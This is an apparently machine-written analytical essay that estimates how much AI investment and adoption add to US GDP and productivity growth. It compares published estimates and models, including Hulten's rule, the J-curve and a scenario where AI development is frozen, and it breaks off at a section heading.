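A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If computer investment made up 1% of GDP and grew 37.4%, it would add about 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. Estimates of AI's contribution differ mainly because people choose different categories and treat imports differently.

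The largest recent estimate, from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to U.S. growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the estimate without a method or an exact period. The estimate is plausible if it counts spending before subtracting imports, but it looks high as a net figure. In the first quarter of 2026, all private investment added 1.35 points to growth and trade subtracted 0.37, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026).

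The claim that AI accounts for a third of US growth comes from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, lists three causes: technology companies' spending on computing, the construction of data centres, and a rise in AI-related shares that has made households richer and readier to spend. The last is a boost to consumer spending rather than investment. When the article appeared in August, official figures put growth at 2.1% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second, so a third was about 0.6 percentage points. Statisticians have since raised the second-quarter figure to 2.2%, which would make a third about 0.7 points.

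In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) present a series that explicitly subtracts imports. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households instead of data centres, they scale the trade adjustment down using capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but that the net contribution varies a lot because imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they jumped.

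The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives a narrower figure. Information-processing equipment added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024.

| Estimate | What it covers | Imports | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | AI-related investment | Treatment not reported | About 1.3 points |
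| Oxford Economics | AI-related developments, apparently including household wealth | Treatment not reported | One third, or 0.6–0.7 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Software, data centres, power facilities, computers | Subtracted, with an adjustment | Varies widely by quarter |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Information-processing equipment | Not subtracted | 0.37 points in 2025 |

The Federal Reserve series comes closest to measuring what the buildout adds to domestic output, but it still includes much spending unrelated to AI. Firms were buying software and building power lines before 2023 and would have continued to do so. Company accounts also mix AI investment with other spending. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because it also owns warehouses and delivery centres.

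Memory chips have become more expensive, so part of the increase in companies' AI budgets goes to higher prices rather than more hardware. Real GDP excludes that part if the price indexes are accurate.

None of these estimates quite measures AI-induced growth, because spending on AI may displace other activity. If builders and electricians move from houses to data centres, the data centres count as growth in the accounts, but total output may hardly change. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and Rainey blames data centres for displacing home building. "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged," the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli told the Journal. Spending by richer shareholders adds to growth, so an estimate limited to investment could also be too low.

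### The buildout and the computer boom of the 1990s

US investment in equipment and intellectual property was slightly lower as a share of GDP in early 2026 than at its peak in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, according to a Federal Reserve note cited by EconoTimes. The share had risen by 0.8 percentage points since 2024. That rise took a little over a year and a half, so it added about half a percentage point of GDP to demand per year, before subtracting imports.

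The comparison is rough because the category also includes aircraft, factory machines and drug research. If spending on those has fallen as a share of GDP since 2000, spending on computing could already exceed its dot-com level while the category's total remains below its peak.

The earlier boom is a useful guide to how much growth such spending can bring. US GDP grew by more than 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000, which was fast but well within the postwar range. Business investment then fell, and the economy went into a mild recession in 2001.

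Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending climbs from 1% to 2% of GDP over two years, it adds about half a percentage point to growth each year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds close to nothing beyond keeping pace with the economy, and if it drops back to 1%, it subtracts what it had added. Announced projects suggest that the rise isn't over, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, expect data-centre investment to increase further.

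The value of the equipment left after a boom depends on its use, but GDP includes the spending on it either way. Telecom companies in the 1990s laid optical fibre that stood idle for years, and GDP still included that investment. It would also include investment in a data centre that nobody ended up needing.

### Productivity since the arrival of generative AI

US productivity growth has picked up, from 1.5% a year in the business cycle before the pandemic to 2.3% since late 2019. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output of nonfarm businesses rose by 2.6% while hours worked rose by only 0.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the research published in 2026 attributes the bulk of the pickup in productivity growth to causes other than automation, although successful automation would also let firms produce more with almost the same amount of labour.

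Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that generative AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, largely because the productivity improvement mostly began before firms had adopted the technology. Even now, most firms use it lightly or not at all. They still expect large and persistent productivity effects in the long run, and they think AI tools are already speeding up research. However, they finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

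The timing of the rise in US productivity above its pre-pandemic trend doesn't clearly point to AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), dates the rise from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But output per hour had fallen during 2022, so a trend line that starts late that year begins at a low point and looks steep. AI also seems unlikely to have moved national figures in 2023, when few firms had done more than try it.

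Industry data are a better test of whether AI has raised productivity growth than the timing of the national pickup. If AI is responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller find that industries with higher AI adoption have tended to have faster productivity growth, which gives this some support. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the national pickup, and differences in adoption do little to explain why it was those industries.

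In the July 2026 note, Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed are information, finance, and professional and business services. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, education and health are in the middle group, and the least exposed include construction, utilities, transport and hospitality.

The industries most exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but they also had it before generative AI existed, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly consistent. If productivity had grown by 3% a year in finance and 0% in construction both before and after 2022, AI would have contributed nothing visible to the gap between them. A gap that widened after 2022 would be evidence of an AI effect, though something else might have happened to finance.

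Some economists see more evidence of AI in the totals. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago originally argued that gains from AI had not yet reached the aggregate statistics. In March, after a large upward revision to the official data, Imas (2026) changed position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and now sees signs of them. The third-quarter figures would strengthen that view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour in nonfinancial corporations, a narrower group of businesses, rose by 5.0% over the year, while manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%. One strong year in part of the economy is suggestive, but similar bursts occurred in 2009 and 2010 without any new technology to explain them.

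### What executives report

Surveys get around some of these problems by asking firms directly. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia put identical questions to nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in their four countries. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results:

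| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on labour productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Effect of AI on employment | No effect at over 90% of firms | −0.7% |

About 69% of the firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, most commonly to generate text. But 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity.

If the 0.29% gain over three years is an average across all firms, it amounts to about 0.1 percentage points a year. The summary's wording could also mean an average across only the minority of firms that noticed any effect, in which case the overall gain would be close to zero. US productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and AI would explain about an eighth of that increase if the 0.29% applies to all firms.

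The forecast is more optimistic but still modest. A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years would add a little under half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Executives expect about two thirds of the job losses to come from reduced hiring.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of executives at typical US firms by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, describes AI adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives report higher productivity and expect further gains, particularly in finance and high-skill services, but the measured gains lag behind the perceived ones. Firms attribute the benefits mostly to innovation and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. Net effects on employment are small, with larger reductions at larger firms and some movement from clerical to technical jobs.

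Executives can overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on productivity. They can't observe how their firm would have done without AI, and a manager who has just approved an expensive AI contract may be inclined to think it is working. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, whom they have reason to impress. But a finance chief may miss small savings spread across thousands of employees.

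*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, far below the 78% in the executive survey. Neither figure measures how much work AI does. Firm size probably explains part of the difference between them, since most American firms are very small and larger firms in the Census data are more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau also asks about use in the past two weeks, which excludes firms that tried a chatbot once.

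### Why faster tasks need not raise total output

In experiments, AI tools consistently speed up particular tasks, such as writing code or answering customers' questions. These results are compatible with AI's small effect on national growth, because the gain from a faster task can shrink at several points before it reaches national output.

A programmer who spends 40% of the week writing code saves 10% of the week if an AI assistant cuts coding time by a quarter. If the programmer puts all that time into equally valuable work, their output rises by about 11%. If programmers account for 5% of the firm's labour costs, the firm becomes about half a percent more productive. But if reviewers who are already fully occupied must approve every change, the firm may release no more software than before.

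Researchers often assume, rather than measure, what people do with the time AI saves them. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some data count all of that time as put to productive use. An employee who finishes early and takes a longer lunch is better off but produces no more.

Task experiments can also overstate AI's benefits by testing it on tasks that suit it. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) warned that quality can stagnate or worsen when people use AI for tasks beyond its abilities or rely on it too much. A different colleague may have to correct the mistakes, or the corrections may happen weeks later, and an experiment that timed only the first draft would miss that work.

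Firms also have to pay for AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that most adopters rent it from providers instead of investing in their own systems. A firm that saves $100,000 of labour and pays $100,000 in AI fees has gained nothing, and Slok says such fees are reducing profit margins at some companies. The provider earns the $100,000, but national output rises only if the workers whose time the firm saved produce something else.

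Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argues in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that a useful tool can leave a business mostly unchanged. Several lenders use AI to review loan documents and check finished applications. She compares this to swapping a factory's steam engine for an electric motor without rearranging the factory floor. The lenders save money on each step but still follow the same steps.

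Official statistics also miss some gains, though too few to hide a large acceleration.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing work around a new technology takes time and money, which could explain why the benefits of AI have been slow to appear. Soto and colleagues cite Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argued in 2021 that a general-purpose technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. They called this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

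The dip occurs because the national accounts count the hours employees spend reorganising a firm but not the value of the improvements they make. Take a firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures and train colleagues to use AI. The other 95 produce $9.5 million, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. Two years later the five return to their old jobs, and the reorganised firm produces $10.8 million a year. Measured productivity has risen by 14% from its low, although the firm is only 8% more productive than when it started.

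Economists call such unrecorded assets intangible capital. The error in measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth is roughly:

understatement = (unrecorded investment ÷ output) × growth of that investment − (intangible capital's share of income) × growth of the intangible stock

Early on, the stock is small and investment is growing fast, so the first term dominates and measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps producing income, so measured growth is too high.

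For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of growth in a given year, firms' unrecorded spending on reorganisation would have to rise that year by about 1% of GDP, or some $300 billion. To hide another point the next year, it would have to rise by a further 1% of GDP. That is conceivable for a year or two, but the J-curve couldn't hide growth of 20%.

Long delays have some historical precedent. Edison's company began selling electric light around 1880, but in Daly's account the large productivity gains came in the 1920s and 1930s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and redesigned their factories accordingly. Computers seemed to follow a similar path. Businesses invested heavily in the mid-1990s with little visible result, and when productivity growth did speed up, it stayed faster for about a decade.

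In the computer example, however, some of the missing productivity was only missing from the first estimates. Official data for 1995 and 1996 initially showed no acceleration, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Today's figures could change in the same way, as the large third-quarter revision already suggests.

A simpler explanation for the small gains is that most firms have barely started using AI. If adoption is as shallow as the surveys indicate, few companies can be in the middle of a costly reorganisation, so the J-curve would explain little. National productivity also shows no dip. It grew 2.4% over the past year, slightly above the postwar average, and if the J-curve applies, true growth must be even higher.

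The theory makes testable predictions. Firms that spend heavily on retraining and redesign should fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later. The most exposed industries should pull ahead of the others after a lag, and the earliest adopters should lead. If firms finish reorganising and their productivity still doesn't improve, the theory is wrong about AI. The test also needs a deadline, because electricity took about forty years, and a defender who allows AI as long could explain away disappointing figures until the 2060s.

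### Growth to date against the postwar baseline

US growth has not left its historical range. Output per hour grew by 2.4% in the latest year, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. A break from that trend would require something like 3.2% a year sustained over a decade. GDP growth also looks ordinary, averaging a little over 2% over the four quarters through the third quarter of 2026. The annual rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, about 2% in each of the next two quarters and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter, based on early data.

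How much of this growth could be due to AI depends on the baseline. Productivity growth is only 0.2 points above the postwar average, but 0.9 points above the 1.5% rate of the previous business cycle. Attributing all 0.9 points to AI would contradict both the industry data and the executives' own reports. Even 0.9 points would be just below the 1 to 1.5 points a year that Syverson attributes to earlier general-purpose technologies at their height.

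The investment boom could be adding more than that to growth while total growth stays within its usual range. If Apollo's 1.3 points were a net effect, GDP would have grown by only about 1% over the past year without AI, and the buildout would have raised growth from a weak rate to a normal one.

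## Growth from current AI if development stopped

Most firms still use AI lightly, so its small effect on growth to date doesn't show how much existing systems could eventually add. To isolate that amount, suppose AI is frozen, meaning its capabilities stop improving at a stated date while people keep adopting existing systems. This rules out AI that improves itself. Cotra's definition uses a similar quantity, the growth a system would cause if everyone who could profit from it used it.

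### What stops and what continues

A halt to AI development could cover more or less of the industry.

| Kind of freeze | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability freeze | Better models | New products, new ways of working, more and cheaper chips |
| Product freeze | Better models, new products, new ways of working | Adoption of existing products, more and cheaper chips |
| Chip freeze | All of the above, and growth in the number of chips | Adoption, within existing computing capacity |

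Productivity could still rise a lot if AI capabilities stopped improving. Firms could connect models to their records, rewrite their procedures and give employees time to practise. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes a US firm that gave its customer service staff an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 14% in the first month and was about 25% higher after three months. Running a model would also get cheaper. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a graphics chip sold in 2007 with one sold in 2024 and finds that the price of a given amount of computing fell by 24% a year. Another ten years at that rate would cut the hardware cost of running a frozen model to about a sixteenth of its current level.

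Under a product freeze, a hospital could buy today's transcription software, but nobody could redesign a clinic around it. This scenario is artificial, but most estimates come close to assuming it because they extrapolate the time AI saves on existing tasks to the whole economy.

A chip freeze would ration AI. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of AI computing goes to research and training, so ending that work could roughly double the capacity available to users. After that, new users would have to outbid existing ones. (All three cases differ from the 1950 thought experiment by Jones and Tonetti, in which machines keep improving but never take on new tasks.)

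Stopping development would also remove some spending from GDP. Korinek and McKelvey put US investment in new models at $110 billion in 2025, or a little under 0.4% of GDP. If that spending ended within a year and nothing replaced it, GDP growth that year would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. The estimates below exclude this effect.

### Hulten's rule

To get from time saved on particular tasks to the output of a whole economy, economists usually rely on a result from Charles Hulten:

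gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP affected × cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping takes up 5% of GDP and AI makes it 40% cheaper. The same bookkeeping then needs resources worth 3% of GDP, which frees 2% to produce other things, so output rises by about 2%. If people wanted no more bookkeeping than before, even free bookkeeping would raise output by only about 5%.

The rule is reliable for small changes. When a task becomes far cheaper, the gain depends on how much more of it people can use, and therefore on the elasticity of substitution. The rule also covers only existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and any effect AI has on research.

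### Acemoglu's estimate and a larger one

Acemoglu applied Hulten's rule to AI in 2024 and concluded that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got about 0.7.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
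| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years (product of the above) | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

The exposed share of GDP accounts for a factor of about three in the tenfold gap. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. The 60% comes from a study based on the abilities a job requires. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses another definition, counting a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

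A broader definition of exposure probably includes tasks on which AI saves less. If AI saved 40% on a fifth of GDP but only 20% on another two fifths, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would fall from 0.68 points a year to 0.46.

Both estimates base the share of tasks where AI is worth its cost on a study of computer vision. At the prices of the time, US firms would have profited from using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu uses that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. Without that fall in costs, the share stays at 23% and their estimate drops to 0.31 points a year.

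Computer vision is a poor guide to language models, though. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price of a comparable answer from a language model fell by 94% a year. The 23% share now looks too low for tasks that need little besides the model, but it may still be reasonable where a firm has to spend heavily on new equipment or retraining.

The estimates of cost savings differ because they use the results of three experiments differently. Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for writers and analysts with the first-month gain of 14% in customer service. He leaves out a 56% gain for programmers because the experiment tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and use the later 25% gain for customer service.

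Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest plausible values of every input, and then the highest. They also compare AI with electricity, which added about 1.3 points to annual productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and with digital technology, which added about 0.8 in the United States around 2000. Electric motors and computers kept improving during those periods, so these figures don't show how much growth a technology adds once its development stops.

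### A study of 100,000 conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, bases its estimate on how people use AI instead of on lists of exposed tasks. The estimate is larger, at 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for a decade, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

Tamkin and McCrory had Anthropic's model Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude and estimate, for each one, how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the typical task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. They matched the tasks to a US government list of what each occupation does, then weighted them by the time workers spend on them and by wages. They assumed no gain on tasks missing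 from the sample, and that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years while its capabilities and people's skill in using it stay the same.

A gain of 1.8% a year adds up to about 20% over a decade, or 0.18 in natural logarithms, which the study uses to measure gains. Cutting a task's time by 80% makes it five times as fast, and the logarithm of five is 1.6. The estimate therefore implies that AI speeds up tasks making up roughly 0.18/1.6, or 11%, of working time weighted by wages.

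Using logarithms treats an 80% saving as a gain of 1.6 instead of 0.8. That is appropriate if firms respond to cheaper reports by ordering enough extra ones to keep reports at the same share of their costs, and if the extra reports are useful. If firms kept doing every task in the same proportions, making 11% of the work five times as fast would free 9% of working time and raise output per hour by about 10% over the decade, or 0.9 points a year. Acemoglu's formula multiplies by the plain percentage saved, so part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the formula.

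The 80% figure is uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long 1,000 software tasks took and compared its estimates with the recorded times. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only a title and a description of each task. This suggests Claude can tell long tasks from short ones about as well as people can. But it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and the test didn't measure how long users spend checking and correcting an answer after they leave the conversation.

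Controlled experiments have found smaller time savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases people took longer with AI. If the true saving were 40% instead of 80%, the estimate would drop from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 0.6. The estimate may also be too high because people tend to use Claude for work it does well. It may be too low because the sample misses less common uses of AI and every use outside Claude's own website and apps.

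The gains are also concentrated. Software developers account for 19% of the total, according to Anthropic, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute little. Even within an occupation, AI does not speed up every task. A home inspector can write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to the house.

Anthropic later lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after also accounting for bottlenecks. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the study with Acemoglu's, gives an adjusted range of 0.7 to 1.2. Anthropic's bottleneck correction, a cut of a third or slightly more, is reasonable. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, the arithmetic above gives 1.3 points a year instead of 1.8, a cut of about 30%.

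### Freezing the models of late 2026

These estimates all describe weaker systems than those now in use. The experiments behind Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023, and the conversations from 2025.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

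The move from assistants to agents affects the cost saving more than it affects any other term in the formula. The early experiments measured how much faster a person works with an assistant, but when an agent delivers a finished project, the client may save nearly the whole fee.

For a rough upper estimate, suppose that current AI could do 41% of all cognitive work for free. Jones and Tonetti assume that pay for cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks and investment kept pace, output would end up about 1.4 times as large, compared with 2.7 times if AI did all cognitive work. The 1.4-fold increase would add 3.3 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, or 1.7 if spread over twenty.

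The assumptions are generous because freelance projects, unlike most office work, come with a written brief and end in something the client can judge. Clients also can't tell in advance which 41% of projects will succeed, so someone has to check them all. But some failed attempts would still save professionals time, and cheaper computing would allow several attempts at each project.

Over ten years, the result is nearly twice Tamkin and McCrory's original estimate and at least four times Anthropic's bottleneck-adjusted figure. Even if AI development stopped now, existing models might raise US productivity growth above its postwar range for a decade. That was hard to argue for the models Acemoglu considered.

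### How large a gain fast growth requires

A one-time gain can only lift growth for so long. If the economy would grow at rate b without AI and is to grow at rate g for n years, AI must raise output by a factor of:

((1 + g)/(1 + b))ⁿ

If output grows 20% a year for ten years instead of a baseline 3%, it ends up larger than it would have been by a factor of (1.20/1.03)¹⁰, or about 4.6. The table gives other factors for the same baseline.

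| Growth to sustain | Total gain needed for 10 years | Total gain needed for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 21 times |
| 30% | 10 times | 105 times |

None of the gains estimated so far could sustain 20% growth for a decade. Even the 2.7-fold gain from automating all cognitive work could sustain it for only about six and a half years. The 1.4-fold gain would last a little over two years, and Tamkin and McCrory's original 20% about fourteen months. The whole world would also have to adopt AI within those periods to produce growth that fast.

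US output per hour would leave its historical range if it grew by more than 3.2% a year over a decade, which would take a much smaller gain from AI than explosive growth would. If growth without that gain matched the 1.5% a year of the last business cycle before the pandemic, AI would have to add about 18% to output per hour in ten years. Tamkin and McCrory's original estimate is just above this threshold, while Anthropic's adjusted estimates, which add up to between 6% and 13%, are below it. Gains between 18% and 4.6 times would be historically unusual without being explosive.

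### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

This arithmetic applies to a technology with a fixed total effect. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention, each with a different effect on growth:

- **The light bulb** made workplaces brighter and safer. Productivity grew faster while businesses installed it, then returned to its earlier growth rate at a higher level.
- **The electric dynamo** led to further innovations, such as new factory layouts. It also kept improving, so each generation of equipment started another round of adoption.
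- **The compound microscope** made research itself more productive, which helped people discover things that had nothing to do with lenses.

Which of these AI can resemble depends on what is frozen. Under a product freeze, AI would be like the light bulb for every business outside research, because they could use only existing products. Under a capability freeze, AI could still have much of the dynamo's effect, because firms could invent products and reorganise around models that no longer improve. In either case, researchers could keep making discoveries with a frozen model, just as a microscope of fixed design can go on revealing new organisms.

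Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence is stronger on what AI could do than on what it has done. For example, their paper *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* reports that about 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI in connection with research in 2023. Such mentions don't show that the companies discovered anything faster.

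They also give reasons for caution. The main advances behind electronic computing were in place by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came about fifty years later. The boost from earlier information technology may also be fading, so generative AI would have to match that boost just to keep growth where it is. In a related paper, *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect a sustained rise in productivity over a long period. That alone would be compatible with unremarkable growth in any one decade.

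### Frozen AI in research

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls the paper's biggest problem. The essay argues that even a mild change, such as more fields advancing through heavy use of computing, could double productivity growth. How long this would last depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

A standard equation for this is:

g = θRA^(−β)

Here g is TFP growth, R is research effort, A is the level of TFP and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Growth is steady only if research effort grows β times as fast as TFP. If research effort grows by 3% a year and TFP by 1%, which is close to the recent US rate, β must be 3.

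Now suppose that frozen AI doubles research effort overnight, after which effort goes on growing by 3% a year. TFP growth doubles to 2%. But technology now advances faster than research effort can keep up with, so growth starts to fall. Differentiating the equation shows that g itself changes at a rate of 3% − 3g a year, and solving for g after t years gives:

g = 1% / (1 − ½e^(−0.03t))

| Years after research effort doubles | TFP growth per year |
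|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 14 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1.1% |

TFP will eventually be 26% higher than it would have been, since 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. Doubling research effort once therefore has another level effect, though a slow one. Even multiplying research effort by 20 would have only a level effect. TFP growth would rise to 20% at first, but fall to about 13% after one year and below 6% after five.

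Growth in the number of AI copies could change the outcome. For TFP growth to stay at 2%, research effort has to grow by 6% a year instead of 3%. If people and AI each did half of the research after the doubling, and human effort kept growing by 3% a year, AI effort would have to grow by 9%, which is slow compared with the recent growth of AI computing. If AI effort kept growing at that rate, it would come to dominate the total, and TFP growth would approach 3%. AI's contribution to growth therefore might not fade even if models never improved. A chip freeze would rule out this effect, apart from gains through more efficient software.

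The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of research. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI systems that propose millions of possible new materials, which somebody then has to make and test. If the number of laboratories grows by only 3% a year and testing is essential, extra AI copies would soon add little.

Doubling the world's research effort would also take a lot of computing power. Davidson, on Planned Obsolescence, puts the number of people working in research and development at about 20 million. He estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could run 300,000 copies of it at once. If each copy worked around the clock and counted as three people, matching the human researchers would have taken about 22 such sets of chips. GPT-4 couldn't have replaced those researchers, and Davidson expected it to bring only a one-time gain. Late-2026 models are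 much better suited to research, so doing research is the most likely way for frozen AI to have a lasting effect on growth.

### Would stalled AI still automate office work?

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas argued that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if AI progress stalled. They thought existing algorithms were good enough as long as companies collected the right data for each job. Bricken said white-collar salaries are so large that collecting this data would be worth the money "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model".

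The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped completely. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. The main problem was that they didn't learn from experience. A model loses the corrections it was given when the session ends, while a human editor notices what an audience likes and improves over months.

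Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing notes to the next. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He used the same point to answer the claim that firms are just slow to adopt AI, arguing that large companies weren't using it to transform their work because it is hard to get ordinary human labour out of it.

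The disagreement is partly about what counts as a stall. Bricken and Douglas assume that no new algorithms are invented but that companies keep training models on new data. A model trained on thousands of recorded tax returns would be better at taxes than its predecessor, so its capabilities would not be frozen in the sense used here. Patel's forecast assumes something closer to a capability freeze. But he thought that more data would make little difference without progress in learning on the job, so the disagreement isn't only about definitions.

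The Remote Labor Index weakens Patel's estimate. He was judging models from mid-2025, and a few months later the best agent completed only 2.5% of the index's projects. A freeze at the end of 2026 would start from a completion rate of 41%. However, an agent can complete a freelance project without knowing the client, so the index doesn't test what Patel thought was missing. A model could complete every project and still be a poor replacement for an employee who has learned over five years which customers complain and which colleagues need reminding. Patel (2025) maintains this objection in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that if developers were close to a system that learned as people do, they wouldn't need to train so many separate skills into their models.

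The two forecasts imply very different growth. Using the same assumptions as before, automating a quarter of cognitive work would eventually raise output by about 21%, or 1.9 percentage points a year over a decade. Automating all of it within five years could add between 3.5 and 22 points a year over that period. Growth would be at the low end if displaced workers produced nothing else and investment didn't respond, and at the high end only if every displaced worker found equally productive work and the capital stock nearly tripled. The capital of US private businesses grew by only 2.7% in 2025, so growth would probably be much nearer the low end.

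Douglas expected very fast automation, but he also made the weak-links argument. He doubted that automated office work would quickly bring material abundance because, he said, building dramatically more takes robots. He described a possible decade in which people have lost office jobs while the supply of physical goods has barely improved.

### Conditions for unremarkable growth

With frozen AI, US productivity growth would probably stay within its postwar range if all of these conditions held:

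- **A modest gain within the decade.** AI adds less than about 18% to output per hour in ten years, beyond a baseline of 1.5% a year.
- **Slow enough adoption.** A gain of 40% would have to take more than twenty years to arrive.
- **Lasting weak links.** Essential work such as construction, care and final approval still depends on people, or on machines that take a long time to build.
- **Limited help with research.** AI doesn't multiply research effort, or laboratories and trials can't keep up with the ideas it produces.
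- **Few additional AI researchers.** The number of AI copies doing research stays small, or grows no faster than the 3% a year assumed for research effort as a whole.
- **No other source of acceleration.** Growth from older technologies holds steady or fades.

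## What would lift growth far above the trend

Even a large one-time gain from AI can sustain 20% growth for only a few years. For fast growth to last, the economy has to keep producing more of whatever limits it, which today is mainly people. Firms can use this year's output to build more machines, but not more workers or researchers. Davidson argues that until birth rates fell, getting richer led to more people, who produced and invented more. AI that could do people's work would restore this feedback loop, since companies can expand an AI workforce by buying chips. The added AI workers could speed up growth by producing goods, including more machines, or by improving technology.

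### Machines that do all the work

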